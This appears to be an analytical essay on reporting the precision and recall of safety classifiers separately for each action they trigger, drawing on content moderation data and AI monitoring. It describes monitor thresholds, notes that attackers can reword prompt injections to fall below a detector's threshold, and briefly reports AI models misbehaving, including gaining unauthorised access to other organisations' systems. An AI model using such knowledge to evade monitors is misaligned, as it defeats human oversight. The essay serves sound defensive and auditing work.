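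OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. To test the monitor, the company recreated a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Recreating a situation lets the model react to an interruption, which an old log can't do, but it covers only the kinds of incident that somebody has already noticed. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less often. Each change sets a new threshold, so the company has to measure false interruptions and misses again.

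Once a rule starts blocking requests, the company also stops seeing what those requests would have led to. For a low-risk rule, such as one against spam, it can log a random 1% of the requests it would otherwise block, let them through, and see what happens. Doing this with requests about weapons would be indefensible, but the company can generate the blocked answer in an isolated system and have an expert judge whether it would have helped anyone cause harm.

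## Content moderation: error rates for removal, reduced visibility and review

Social media companies were using one classifier's predictions to trigger several actions long before AI companies did. They also publish more about their mistakes, partly because European Union law now requires it.

When a post gets a high score, a platform can delete it, queue it for moderators, cover it with a warning or show it to fewer people (demotion). Facebook combined several of these actions against false news. According to Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* (2025), a classifier predicted how likely a fact-checker was to rate a post false, and Facebook used the prediction to choose which posts to send to fact-checkers. If they rated a post false, Facebook showed it lower in people's feeds. Facebook also labelled misinformation, and reported in 2020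 that 95% of people who saw a warning label declined to view the post. A label that stops nearly everyone from viewing a post has much the same effect as removing it, so the company should take almost as much care to avoid applying one wrongly.

Wrongful demotions are probably the hardest mistakes to find. People notice when a post disappears, but someone whose post reaches fewer readers may assume that nobody liked it.

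### Meta's thresholds by region and by action

Platforms rarely publish their thresholds. The Polis Project's *Algorithmic Politics* reports that Meta lowered its confidence threshold for flagging and taking down Arabic content in Palestine to 40% and then to 25% after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023.

The numbers may have applied to a milder action. They probably come from a Wall Street Journal investigation published that month, which Senator Warren's office cited in a letter to Meta. The investigation's headline refers to "suppressing comments". The Intercept (2023) also reported that Instagram was moving some comments to the bottom of the page, where readers had to click to see them. Meta confirmed that it was hiding comments with the Palestinian flag emoji in contexts it considered offensive.

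Whether a 25% threshold is reasonable depends heavily on the action. If the scores were calibrated, a comment just above the threshold would have a three in four chance of being harmless, so deleting it would be hard to defend. Hiding such comments behind a click does less damage, but most of the mistakes affected people in one region.

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, confirms that Meta changed its thresholds because of the conflict and had not restored them by December 11, 2023. Removing a post usually also adds a "strike" to the author's account, and repeated strikes can lead to a suspension. Meta withheld strikes for posts that it removed automatically because they matched a bank of known material, so that a wrongful removal would not also count towards a suspension.

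In January 2025 Meta raised its thresholds and dropped some automated actions. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that automatic filters would focus on illegal and very serious violations, and that Meta would act on lesser ones only after someone reported them. Meta would require "much higher confidence" before the filters removed content. Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta would catch less harmful content as a result. Joel Kaplan, a Meta executive, wrote that the company was ending most demotions of posts that its systems predicted might break the rules, and would require greater confidence for the rest.

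Platformer later confirmed that Meta had entirely stopped demoting misinformation in the United States. Meta had found in its own analyses that its classifiers could cut the reach of hoaxes by more than 90%. After the change, the classifiers no longer reduced exposure to hoaxes there, even if they were as accurate as before.

Meta reported about 50% fewer enforcement mistakes in the United States in the first quarter of 2025 than in the previous quarter. It did not explain how it calculated this, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025). In Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), the reduction since the policy changes began had grown to more than 75%.

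Meta's drop in mistakes doesn't necessarily mean its precision improved, because it was also removing less. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025) reports that removals of hateful posts fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million a year later, and actions against bullying fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million. A company that goes from 1,000 removals with 100 mistakes to 500 removals with 50 mistakes has halved its mistakes, but its precision is still 90%. Meta's figures on mistakes are for the United States and its removal figures are not, so we can't use them to tell whether its precision changed. Meta didn't publish worldwide precision figures until late 2025, too late for a comparison.

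### YouTube's switch to automatic removal in 2020

YouTube normally relies on both software and human reviewers. When the pandemic kept many reviewers away from work in 2020, the company chose to remove more videos without a person checking them first rather than leave more harmful videos online. This created a natural experiment, because the same kind of alert began to trigger a different action.

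Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) gives the number of removals for the second quarter, and Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* gives the appeals and reinstatements for both quarters. The last column uses figures from Google (2022).

| | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 | Jul–Sep 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | About 6 million | 11.4 million | 5.6 million |
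| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 | 271,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 | 29,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | About 2.8% | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% | 11% |
| Reinstatements as a share of removals | About 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.5% |

Uploaders appealed about as often as before the switch, but their appeals succeeded twice as often. The additional removals were probably much less accurate than the usual ones. If YouTube had reinstated 0.7% of the 6 million videos it would have removed anyway, which was the earlier rate, the other 5.4 million removals would account for 120,000 reinstatements. That is a rate of 2.2%, about three times the earlier one.

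A YouTube alert that would once have sent a video to a reviewer could now remove it, so uploaders suffered mistakes that a reviewer would have caught. This could happen without the software getting worse, and an accuracy figure for the software alone might have stayed the same throughout. The decision is also consistent with weighing the harm from each kind of error, since a company that loses its reviewers should lower its threshold for acting automatically.

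The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI* reports that YouTube "accepted a lower level of accuracy". It gave up the most precision where it thought a miss would do the most harm. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. Comment removals tripled from the previous quarter, but the number of channels closed stayed at about 2 million. By September, YouTube was bringing human moderators back.

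The comparison is imperfect because the pandemic probably also changed what people uploaded and how much time they had to appeal, and because some appeals in one quarter concern removals from the quarter before. Google also redefined its appeals total in June 2020 to exclude appeals against actions other than removal, such as age restrictions. If the first-quarter total still included those, appeals against removals rose by more than the table shows.

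#### What appeals can show about precision

Even if every appeal is decided correctly, appeals data can only show that precision lies within a very wide range. In the second quarter of 2020, YouTube removed 11.4 million videos, reinstated 161,000 on appeal and rejected 164,000 appeals. If those decisions were right, at least 1.4% of the removals were mistakes and at least 1.4% were correct. Nobody appealed the other 97%, so precision could have been anywhere between 1.4% and 98.6%. It was surely much nearer the top, since many uploaders who didn't appeal presumably knew they had broken the rules, but the appeals data don't show how near it was.

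Appeals are a better guide to changes in accuracy. By the third quarter of 2022, uploaders were appealing a larger share of removals, but YouTube was reinstating a smaller share of the videos it had removed. If YouTube judged appeals as it had before, its removals had probably become more accurate.

Appeals against removals can't reveal harmful videos that stayed online. Google measures those separately, as the share of all views that go to videos that break its rules. That share was 0.10% to 0.11% in the third quarter of 2022.

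### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on how online platforms handle illegal and harmful content. Article 15(1)(e) requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error of the automated means" (quoted in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a 2026 paper on how to check the quality of moderation). Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must also break these indicators down by official language.

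The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), which gives every platform the same forms to fill in. The largest platforms first used them for the second half of 2025. The forms count actions in considerable detail but ask for much less detail about mistakes:

| Information | How the forms split it |
|---|---|
| Number of restrictions | Removed, access disabled, demoted, age-restricted, interaction restricted, labelled, payments stopped, service or account suspended or closed |
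| Accuracy, precision and recall | By classifier, by language, and by whether the platform acted on its own initiative or after a notice |
| Complaints and their outcomes | Visibility of content, access to the service, accounts and payments |

The accuracy figures cover only "automatically removed content". Platforms have to count the posts they automatically demote, but the forms have no row for how many of those demotions were mistakes. Readers can therefore compare the precision of automatic removal between languages, such as Bulgarian and Swedish, but can't compare the precision of demotion with that of removal.

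The forms put complaints about removals, disabled access and reduced visibility in the same row, so they don't supply the missing error rates for each action. If a platform reverses 30% of those decisions, outsiders can't tell whether most of the mistakes were in deleting posts or demoting them. Complaints about account suspensions and closures have their own row, so readers can see how many of those decisions were reversed.

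The forms also have one column for the number of restrictions that followed purely automatic detection and another for the number that were demotions, but they don't show how many demotions followed purely automatic detection. Platforms may add further breakdowns, and the Commission encourages them to.

A second source of data, the DSA Transparency Database, records each decision to restrict content and the reason for it. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected 630 million of these records from eight platforms for the second half of 2025. The database allows very detailed counts of actions, but it doesn't identify the posts, so outsiders can't check a sample to see whether the decisions were right.

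#### Recall for content that a platform removed

The forms' request for the recall of automatically removed content is ambiguous, because recall also depends on harmful content that the system did not remove. Suppose users publish 1,000 harmful posts. A classifier removes 300 automatically, sends 500 to moderators, who delete them all, and misses 200. The recall of automatic removal is 30%, and the recall of the classifier's alerts is 80%. If the company knows only about the 800 posts it deleted, it may calculate recall as 300 out of 800, or 37.5%.

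Differences like these might explain some strange results in the first harmonised reports. Trujillo and colleagues found that most platforms reported near-perfect figures, but Facebook and Instagram reported low recall. YouTube's recall was near zero for users' content and near perfect for advertisements. The near-zero figure could mean that YouTube's classifiers miss almost all violations, or that they find many and send them to human reviewers. Readers could distinguish these explanations only if YouTube reported recall separately for each action.

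All eight platforms also had problems with the formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness of their data, and some gave information in their reports that differed from what they gave in the database. Earlier research found that Facebook, Instagram and X reported heavy use of fully automated moderation but did not describe the corresponding actions as fully automated in the database. If a platform doesn't consistently record whether a person was involved, it can't reliably calculate a separate error rate for automatic removals.

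*Accounting for Trust and Safety* describes a method for checking moderation quality that requires a target the company declared independently of its operational counts. The EU forms include a description of the settings of automated tools, but no numerical field for a target such as a maximum false-positive rate. An outsider who reads that precision was 95% therefore can't tell whether the company met its own standard.

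### Comparing TikTok and Meta

TikTok and Meta both published figures in 2026 that appear to measure precision. TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the EU were later confirmed as accurate, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of around 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram.

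| | TikTok | Facebook and Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | 97.6% | About 91% and 92% |
| Place | European Union | Worldwide |
| Period | July–December 2025 | End of the first half of 2026 |
| Who decided | Software alone | Software and human reviewers |
| Rules covered | Community guidelines, terms of service, advertising and shop rules | Community standards |

TikTok could have the higher figure because it counts easier cases, so these figures don't show that it makes fewer mistakes. Removing an obviously fake product listing, for example, may be much easier than judging a political insult.

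In the first half of 2025, TikTok (2025) reported 27.8 million removals and an accuracy of 99.2%, which is an error rate of 0.8%. In the second half, it included comments for the first time and reported about 112 million removals and an error rate of 2.4%. Because the second figure includes comments, the increase doesn't necessarily mean that video moderation got worse. TikTok made 93.8% of the second-half removals automatically, and a 2.4% error rate among those would be about 2.5 million wrongful removals.

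TikTok's worldwide figures also show that an error rate depends on what it covers. The company removed 175.3 million videos in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. The reinstated videos were 4.8% of those removed, twice the error rate in the EU report, even though many wrongly removed videos are probably never reinstated. Both figures can be correct, because the worldwide one covers only videos and includes removals by people.

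Meta's method is better documented. The company samples the content it acted on, has people label it, and calculates precision with a 95% confidence range. Sometimes two people review a case, and a third settles any disagreement. But Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes the figure both as the precision of content the company "actioned" and as that of content it "removed", so it isn't clear whether warning screens count. If they do, and one action in ten was a warning, Facebook's 91% could combine 95% precision for removals with 55% for warnings.

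According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company also wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. This figure is much more flattering than a precision of about 90%, but the two are compatible because Meta removed less than 1% of all content. The 0.1% figure is useful for estimating the risk that any given post will be wrongly removed. Once a post has been removed, precision is more useful, and it puts the chance of a mistake at about one in ten. With hundreds of billions of posts each quarter, a rate just under 0.1% could also mean hundreds of millions of mistakes.

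An average over several months can also hide short failures. Meta reported that its rate of mistakes was steady except for a very brief period at the end of 2025, when a bug more than doubled its false positives.

#### When the reviewer is also a model

Automatic removal and human review are becoming harder to tell apart. By June 2026, large language models had replaced people for about half of Meta's review requests, and Meta aimed to automate at least 90% of them in some categories by the end of the year (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, citing the Financial Times).

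If a classifier proposes a removal and a language model approves it, no person is involved, so the removal should count as automatic under the EU's forms. A platform that replaces its human reviewers with a language model could report far more automatic removals, with a different precision, without changing its first classifier. Readers would need separate figures for posts that one classifier removed directly and posts that a second model reviewed.

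Meta told the Financial Times that its models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. These figures are relative, so they don't show how often the models or the reviewers are wrong. For example, if reviewers were wrong in 10% of cases, the models would be wrong in 8.7%.

### How far the evidence applies to AI safeguards

The YouTube case is the most useful of these for AI companies because it doesn't depend on anything specific to video. An AI company that runs out of reviewers and starts blocking what it used to escalate should also expect more wrongful blocks, even if its classifier stays the same. The EU forms also show that companies can count actions by type at very large scale, but that readers can learn little about mistakes from the counts unless someone checks a sample of each type of action.

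Error rates from content moderation are a poor guide to those of AI safety classifiers. Meta's 91% depends on its own rules, its thresholds and how common violations are on its platforms. Requests for help with biological weapons are presumably far rarer than nudity or bullying, and that alone would make precision much lower.

Mistakes are also easier to check and correct on a content platform than in a chatbot. A deleted video still exists on the company's servers, so a second person can watch it months later and the company can put it back. When a chatbot refuses a request before writing anything, the company has only the request to review, and the user may have given up or gone elsewhere before anyone finds the mistake.

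An agent's actions are even harder to relabel later than posts on a platform, because the files that made a command dangerous may have changed since. AI companies therefore have to save more context when an alert occurs than platforms do. If a monitor wrongly allows a command that deletes the only copy of a database, finding the mistake later won't restore the data.

Wrongly removing a post or account can do harm even if it is later restored. In October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes on a day of national demonstrations. Organisers said that the account disappeared at the height of the events and that administrators could not get back in for several hours. A report that counted only permanent removals would omit this mistake. Meta has recognised in at least one case that delay matters, telling Brazil's electoral court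 that a person would review within two hours any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts.

An AI company can use the platforms' methods to measure the precision of its blocks, but they will be much less help in counting its misses. Millions of people see public posts and can report what the classifiers missed, and a platform can sample views to estimate how much harmful content remains. In a random sample of 10,000 views at YouTube's 2022 rate, about ten would be of videos that broke the rules. Usually only the user sees a private conversation with a chatbot, so nobody else can report a miss.

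## What a report by action should contain, and the objections to it

A report by action gives each action its own column. This one covers an invented month of traffic for classifier A. As in the earlier example, reviewers had time to open 6,000 of the 10,000 escalated cases. The thresholds are estimated probabilities of harm, and the ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| | Block | Escalate | Log only |
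|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier version and threshold | Version 3, above 70% | Version 3, 1.25% to 70% | Version 3, 0.05% to 1.25% |
| Unit | Exchange | Exchange | Exchange |
| Traffic and dates | All 1,000,000 chats, March | The same | The same |
| Alerts | 600 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Precision | 83% | 3.0% (2.3–3.8%) | 0.2% (0.1–0.4%) |
| False-positive rate | 0.01% | 0.97% | 5.0% |
| Harmful exchanges first caught by this action | 500 | 300 (230–380) | 100 (50–180) |
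| Outcome after review | No review before the block | 108 harmful and 44 harmless exchanges stopped | No review |
| Delay | None | Median 20 minutes; a quarter of opened cases were too late | Not applicable |
| Reversed on appeal | 2 | 1 | Not applicable |
| Source of labels | People read all 600 | Random sample of 2,000 | Random sample of 5,000 |

The system stopped 608 harmful exchanges, 500 by blocking them and 108 through review. It also stopped 144 harmless ones. A reader could not work out either total from the pooled detection rate of 90%.

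The 83% precision of blocks has no interval because people read every blocked exchange in March. It is exact for that month, assuming the labels are right. As a forecast for April, it has an interval of about 80% to 86%, even if the traffic stays the same.

The company should also publish what it found in traffic that raised no alert. Here, reviewers found nothing harmful in a sample of 3,000, but there could still be up to 940 misses in that traffic as a whole.

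The rows for traffic and alert volume can reveal a classifier that isn't running. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month classifier gap it had not noticed earlier, apparently the period when contractors' chats ran without bioweapon filters. A monthly count of alerts for those chats would have been zero throughout the gap.

### Counting each exchange once

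An exchange that A scores at 90% passes all three thresholds. The report above counts it once, under the most severe action it triggered. A company can instead count every exchange above each threshold, which puts this one in all three columns.

| Action | Alerts, each counted once | Precision | Alerts, everything above the threshold | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 600 | 83% | 600 | 83% | 50% |
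| Escalate | 10,000 | 3.0% | 10,600 | 7.5% | 80% |
| Log | 50,000 | 0.2% | 60,600 | 1.5% | 90% |

Counting each exchange once shows the work that an action creates. A's reviewers find one harmful exchange in every 33 they open. They would expect one in 13 from the 7.5% figure, which includes 600 exchanges that the system blocks before anyone reviews them.

The second method is useful for planning. If the company switched off automatic blocking and sent those 600 exchanges to reviewers, the queue's precision would be 7.5%. A report can include both counts if it labels them.

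### An open detector with two thresholds

The model card for *bert-tiny-injection-detector*, an open prompt-injection detector from March 2026, already reports some figures by action. The sample code blocks inputs that score at least 0.9403, sends those that score below that but at least 0.8692 to a reviewer, and allows the rest.

| | Block threshold | Review threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 95.6% | 96.9% |
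| False-positive rate | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Precision on test data (49% attacks) | 98.9% | 98.0% |
| Estimated precision if 2% of traffic is attacks | 66% | 50% |

According to the card, roughly one block in three would be a mistake if attacks made up 2% of traffic. A buyer who saw only the 98.9% figure would expect about one block in 90 to be a mistake.

Both columns count everything above the threshold, so the 50% doesn't describe what reviewers would see. Their queue would contain only inputs that score between the two thresholds, which are about 1.2% of attacks and 1.0% of harmless inputs. Applying the published rates to a million inputs, of which 20,000 are attacks, gives:

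| | Attacks | Harmless inputs | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 19,130 | 9,800 | 66% |
| Sent to review | 250 | 9,500 | 2.5% |
| Allowed | 630 | 960,700 | 0.07% |

A company that planned for 50% precision would expect half the cases to be attacks, but its reviewers would find about one attack in every 40 cases. The inputs just above the blocking threshold are probably not much more suspicious than those just below it. Under the costs assumed for classifier A, blocking is better than review only when the chance of harm is above 70%, so the company should review many of the inputs that this detector blocks.

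The real figures could be worse, because the developer had no separate test set and measured accuracy on the same data used to set the thresholds.

### Buyers need one number to compare classifiers

A buyer choosing between thirty detectors won't study a table for each, so some developers offer a single score. TestSavantAI, for example, rates its models with a "Guardrail Effectiveness Score" that combines the share of attacks that succeed with the share of harmless requests the model rejects.

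Any such score gives a relative weight to missed attacks and wrongful rejections, and the right weight depends on the action. Suppose a score averaged the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless requests allowed. A detector that caught 99% of attacks and flagged 9% of harmless requests would score 95%, as would one that caught 91% and flagged 1%. The first might be better for choosing what to log, but if alerts blocked requests, it would wrongly block nine times as many.

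Buyers are right to want one number for a shortlist, but it should refer to the action they care about most. For automatic blocks, that could be the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. For a system with several actions, it could be the net gain at stated costs. The net gain was 590,000 for classifier A and 390,000 for classifier B, although B had slightly better pooled rates. Buyers can then read the full reports for the shortlisted classifiers.

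### The deployer sets the actions, not the developer

This objection holds when one company builds the classifier and another uses it. The developer of an open detector can't know how long a customer's reviewers take or how many users win their appeals.

Precision also depends on how common attacks are in the customer's traffic. At its blocking threshold, the open detector has an estimated precision of 66% if 2% of inputs are attacks, but only about 9% if 0.1% are. The card advises users to recalibrate the thresholds on their own traffic if the share or style of attacks differs significantly.

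The developer and the customer should therefore divide the report. The developer can publish detection and false-positive rates at several thresholds. Publishing the score and label of every test item would be better, because customers could then calculate the rates at any threshold. The customer can add alert volume, precision, review outcomes, delays and reversals. Anthropic and OpenAI build classifiers and also decide what the alerts do in their own chatbots, so they can complete the whole report for those products.

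### A calibrated score would serve every action

Comet, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI applications, describes the output of its Opik Guard model as "a calibrated probability that the input is an attack". Customers then set their own threshold. If the scores really are calibrated on a customer's traffic, the customer can estimate precision and detection at any threshold without labelling anything. Writing $p_i$ for the score of item $i$, $\tau$ for the threshold and $n_\tau$ for the number of items above it:

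$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{n_\tau}\sum_{p_i > \tau} p_i, \qquad \text{detection rate} = \frac{\sum_{p_i > \tau} p_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

The first formula is the average score of the flagged items. The second divides the expected number of harmful items above the threshold by the expected number in all traffic.

But the customer has to check that the scores are calibrated, and can do that only by labeling items at different score levels. If the open detector's scores were calibrated on its own test data, roughly 90% of the inputs that scored between 0.87 and 0.94 would have been attacks. The published rates imply that only about 56% were. Comet's model may not have this fault, but a buyer would need results at several thresholds to find out.

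Tiny errors in the lowest scores can also distort the estimated detection rate. About 0.01% of A's unflagged exchanges are harmful. If their scores averaged 0.04%, the formula would give about 376 misses instead of 100, and A's estimated detection rate would fall from 90% to about 71%. An error of 0.03 percentage points would be too small to see on most calibration plots.

Good calibration is still valuable because it lets a company predict the effects of a new threshold before testing it. But it can't replace the report by action, because scores don't show whether a reviewer opened a case in time.

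### Rare actions give tiny samples

Suppose a company suspends 12 accounts in a month and finds that 11 of the suspensions were correct. The precision is 92%, with an interval from about 65% to 99%. If the company pooled the suspensions with A's 600 blocks, the precision would be 83.5%, with a much narrower interval. But if half of the suspensions had been wrong, the pooled figure would still have been 82.7%, so it gives almost no information about the accuracy of suspensions.

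The company should publish the counts and the wide interval. It can narrow the interval by combining several months of suspensions, provided the rules haven't changed.

Sometimes a larger sample doesn't exist. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts after the company's models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The first stage looked for signs of internet access and escalated 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known incidents and no others as severe. Even if those four were typical, finding four out of four is compatible with a detection rate as low as 47%. Searching more transcripts wouldn't raise that lower limit unless Anthropic learned of more incidents in some other way.

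A small sample can be enough to expose a serious weakness. Nearly 99% of the open detector's test data came from one source, on which it caught 96% of attacks at the blocking threshold. On a source with only 52 examples, it caught 22%. Even if only 23 of those examples were attacks, the confidence interval would be about 10% to 42%, far below 96%. The warning in the card that this figure isn't statistically robust is correct, but a buyer would want to know about it.

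### More figures allow selective reporting

A company that reports ten figures for each of three actions can put the most flattering figure in its press release. It may also mistake chance variation for progress. If it compares 20 independent figures with last quarter's and nothing has really changed, there is a 64% chance that at least one difference will be statistically significant at the 5% level.

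The remedy is to decide the table's layout and choose one main figure for each action before collecting the data. The company should then publish every cell and give a reason for each empty one.

Counting each exchange once also makes omissions easier to spot, because the alerts and the unflagged traffic have to add up to the total. If A's report left out escalations, 10,000 exchanges would be missing. A blended figure lacks this check, and the company can still choose which alerts to pool. This objection is a good reason to standardise reports by action rather than go back to one number.

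### Thresholds help attackers

For open models, secrecy achieves little. Anyone can download the prompt-injection detector and reword an attack until it scores below 0.8692.

The operator of a closed system has more information to protect. Attackers can find a blocking threshold by trial and error because they see which requests fail, but they usually can't tell when a request has been logged or sent to a reviewer. Publishing the escalation rules could show them how to avoid attention. A list of attack types that the classifier often misses would help them even more.

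Precision and false-positive rates are much less useful to attackers. A company can therefore publish them, keep the exact thresholds and the list of misses private, and give auditors everything. It can publish detection rates as ranges. A's public report might state that blocks stop between 25% and 60% of harmful exchanges, and that review stops between 25% and 50% of the harmful cases it receives.

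The public then has to trust that the private figures support the published ranges. A dispute over Anthropic's reporting shows why an outsider should check them.

#### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, rates the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the rating was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

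Anthropic's redactions made its monitoring look better than it was, whatever the reason for them. The review shows how outside auditing can partly correct this. The public still can't read the redacted examples, but it now knows they would make the monitoring look worse.

Jurkovic and colleagues based METR's review solely on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote but did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions. Auditors of a report by action should get a sample of the labelled cases as well as the report, because they can't check a precision of 83% from the table alone.

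Anthropic also had its own model, Claude Mythos 5, compare a draft of the report with internal documents, Slack channels and code. According to The Next Web, the review called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and noted that Anthropic had fully redacted an informative incident. This criticism agrees with METR's, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing it, though a company's own model isn't an independent auditor and the review took 24 minutes.

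Auditors can at least tell readers whether the missing information matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A report by action could include a similar statement for each action. Anthropic's risk report already covers after-the-fact monitoring and blocking classifiers under separate headings, so readers could learn from such statements which looks weaker in the private evidence.

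Such a statement is less helpful when a company withholds most of the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is about research speed rather than monitoring, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence involved, but readers can't weigh that evidence themselves. Anthropic's reason was that the information could accelerate other AI developers. That would be a weak reason to withhold a classifier's false-positive rate, because a competitor could learn very little from it about how to build a better model.

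### Reports go stale when thresholds move

Suppose the 100 least suspicious exchanges that A blocks are 50% harmful. In April the company raises the blocking threshold and sends exchanges like these to reviewers instead. If traffic is otherwise the same as in March, the figures change as follows:

| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of blocks | 83% | 90% |
| Detection rate of blocks | 50% | 45% |
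| False-positive rate of blocks | 0.010% | 0.005% |
| Precision of escalations | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Pooled precision | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Pooled detection rate | 90% | 90% |

The objection is correct that the March report is now out of date. The pooled figures haven't changed, but only because they never depended on the blocking threshold. A manager who relied on them wouldn't notice that the company now blocks half as many harmless exchanges.

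Each report should give the classifier version and the dates, and the company should keep a public record of when it changed a threshold, even if it doesn't publish the value. If the company keeps its labelled sample with the original scores, it can recalculate precision and false-positive rates for a new threshold in minutes. It needs new labels when the classifier or the traffic changes, and new measurements of delay and review outcomes when the review queue grows or shrinks.

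### When one figure is enough

If every alert leads to the same action at one fixed threshold, the pooled figures already describe that action, and splitting them would add nothing. A company that sends every alert to one review queue could publish a single column of figures. If the company only wants to check whether the threshold still keeps false positives within budget, it needs one number.

Reporting accuracy in a single column works only if flags trigger the same action for every customer. Flags on Claude Fable 5 led to a fallback for some customers and a refusal for others, so a single column would have combined two actions.

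Researchers can also use a single figure to compare early versions of a classifier before anyone has decided what its alerts will trigger. Catrambone, who developed a small jailbreak detector at Guardrails AI, lists accuracy and AUROC as metrics in the metadata of its model card. If researchers already know that the classifier will block requests automatically, they should instead compare detection rates at a low false-positive rate.
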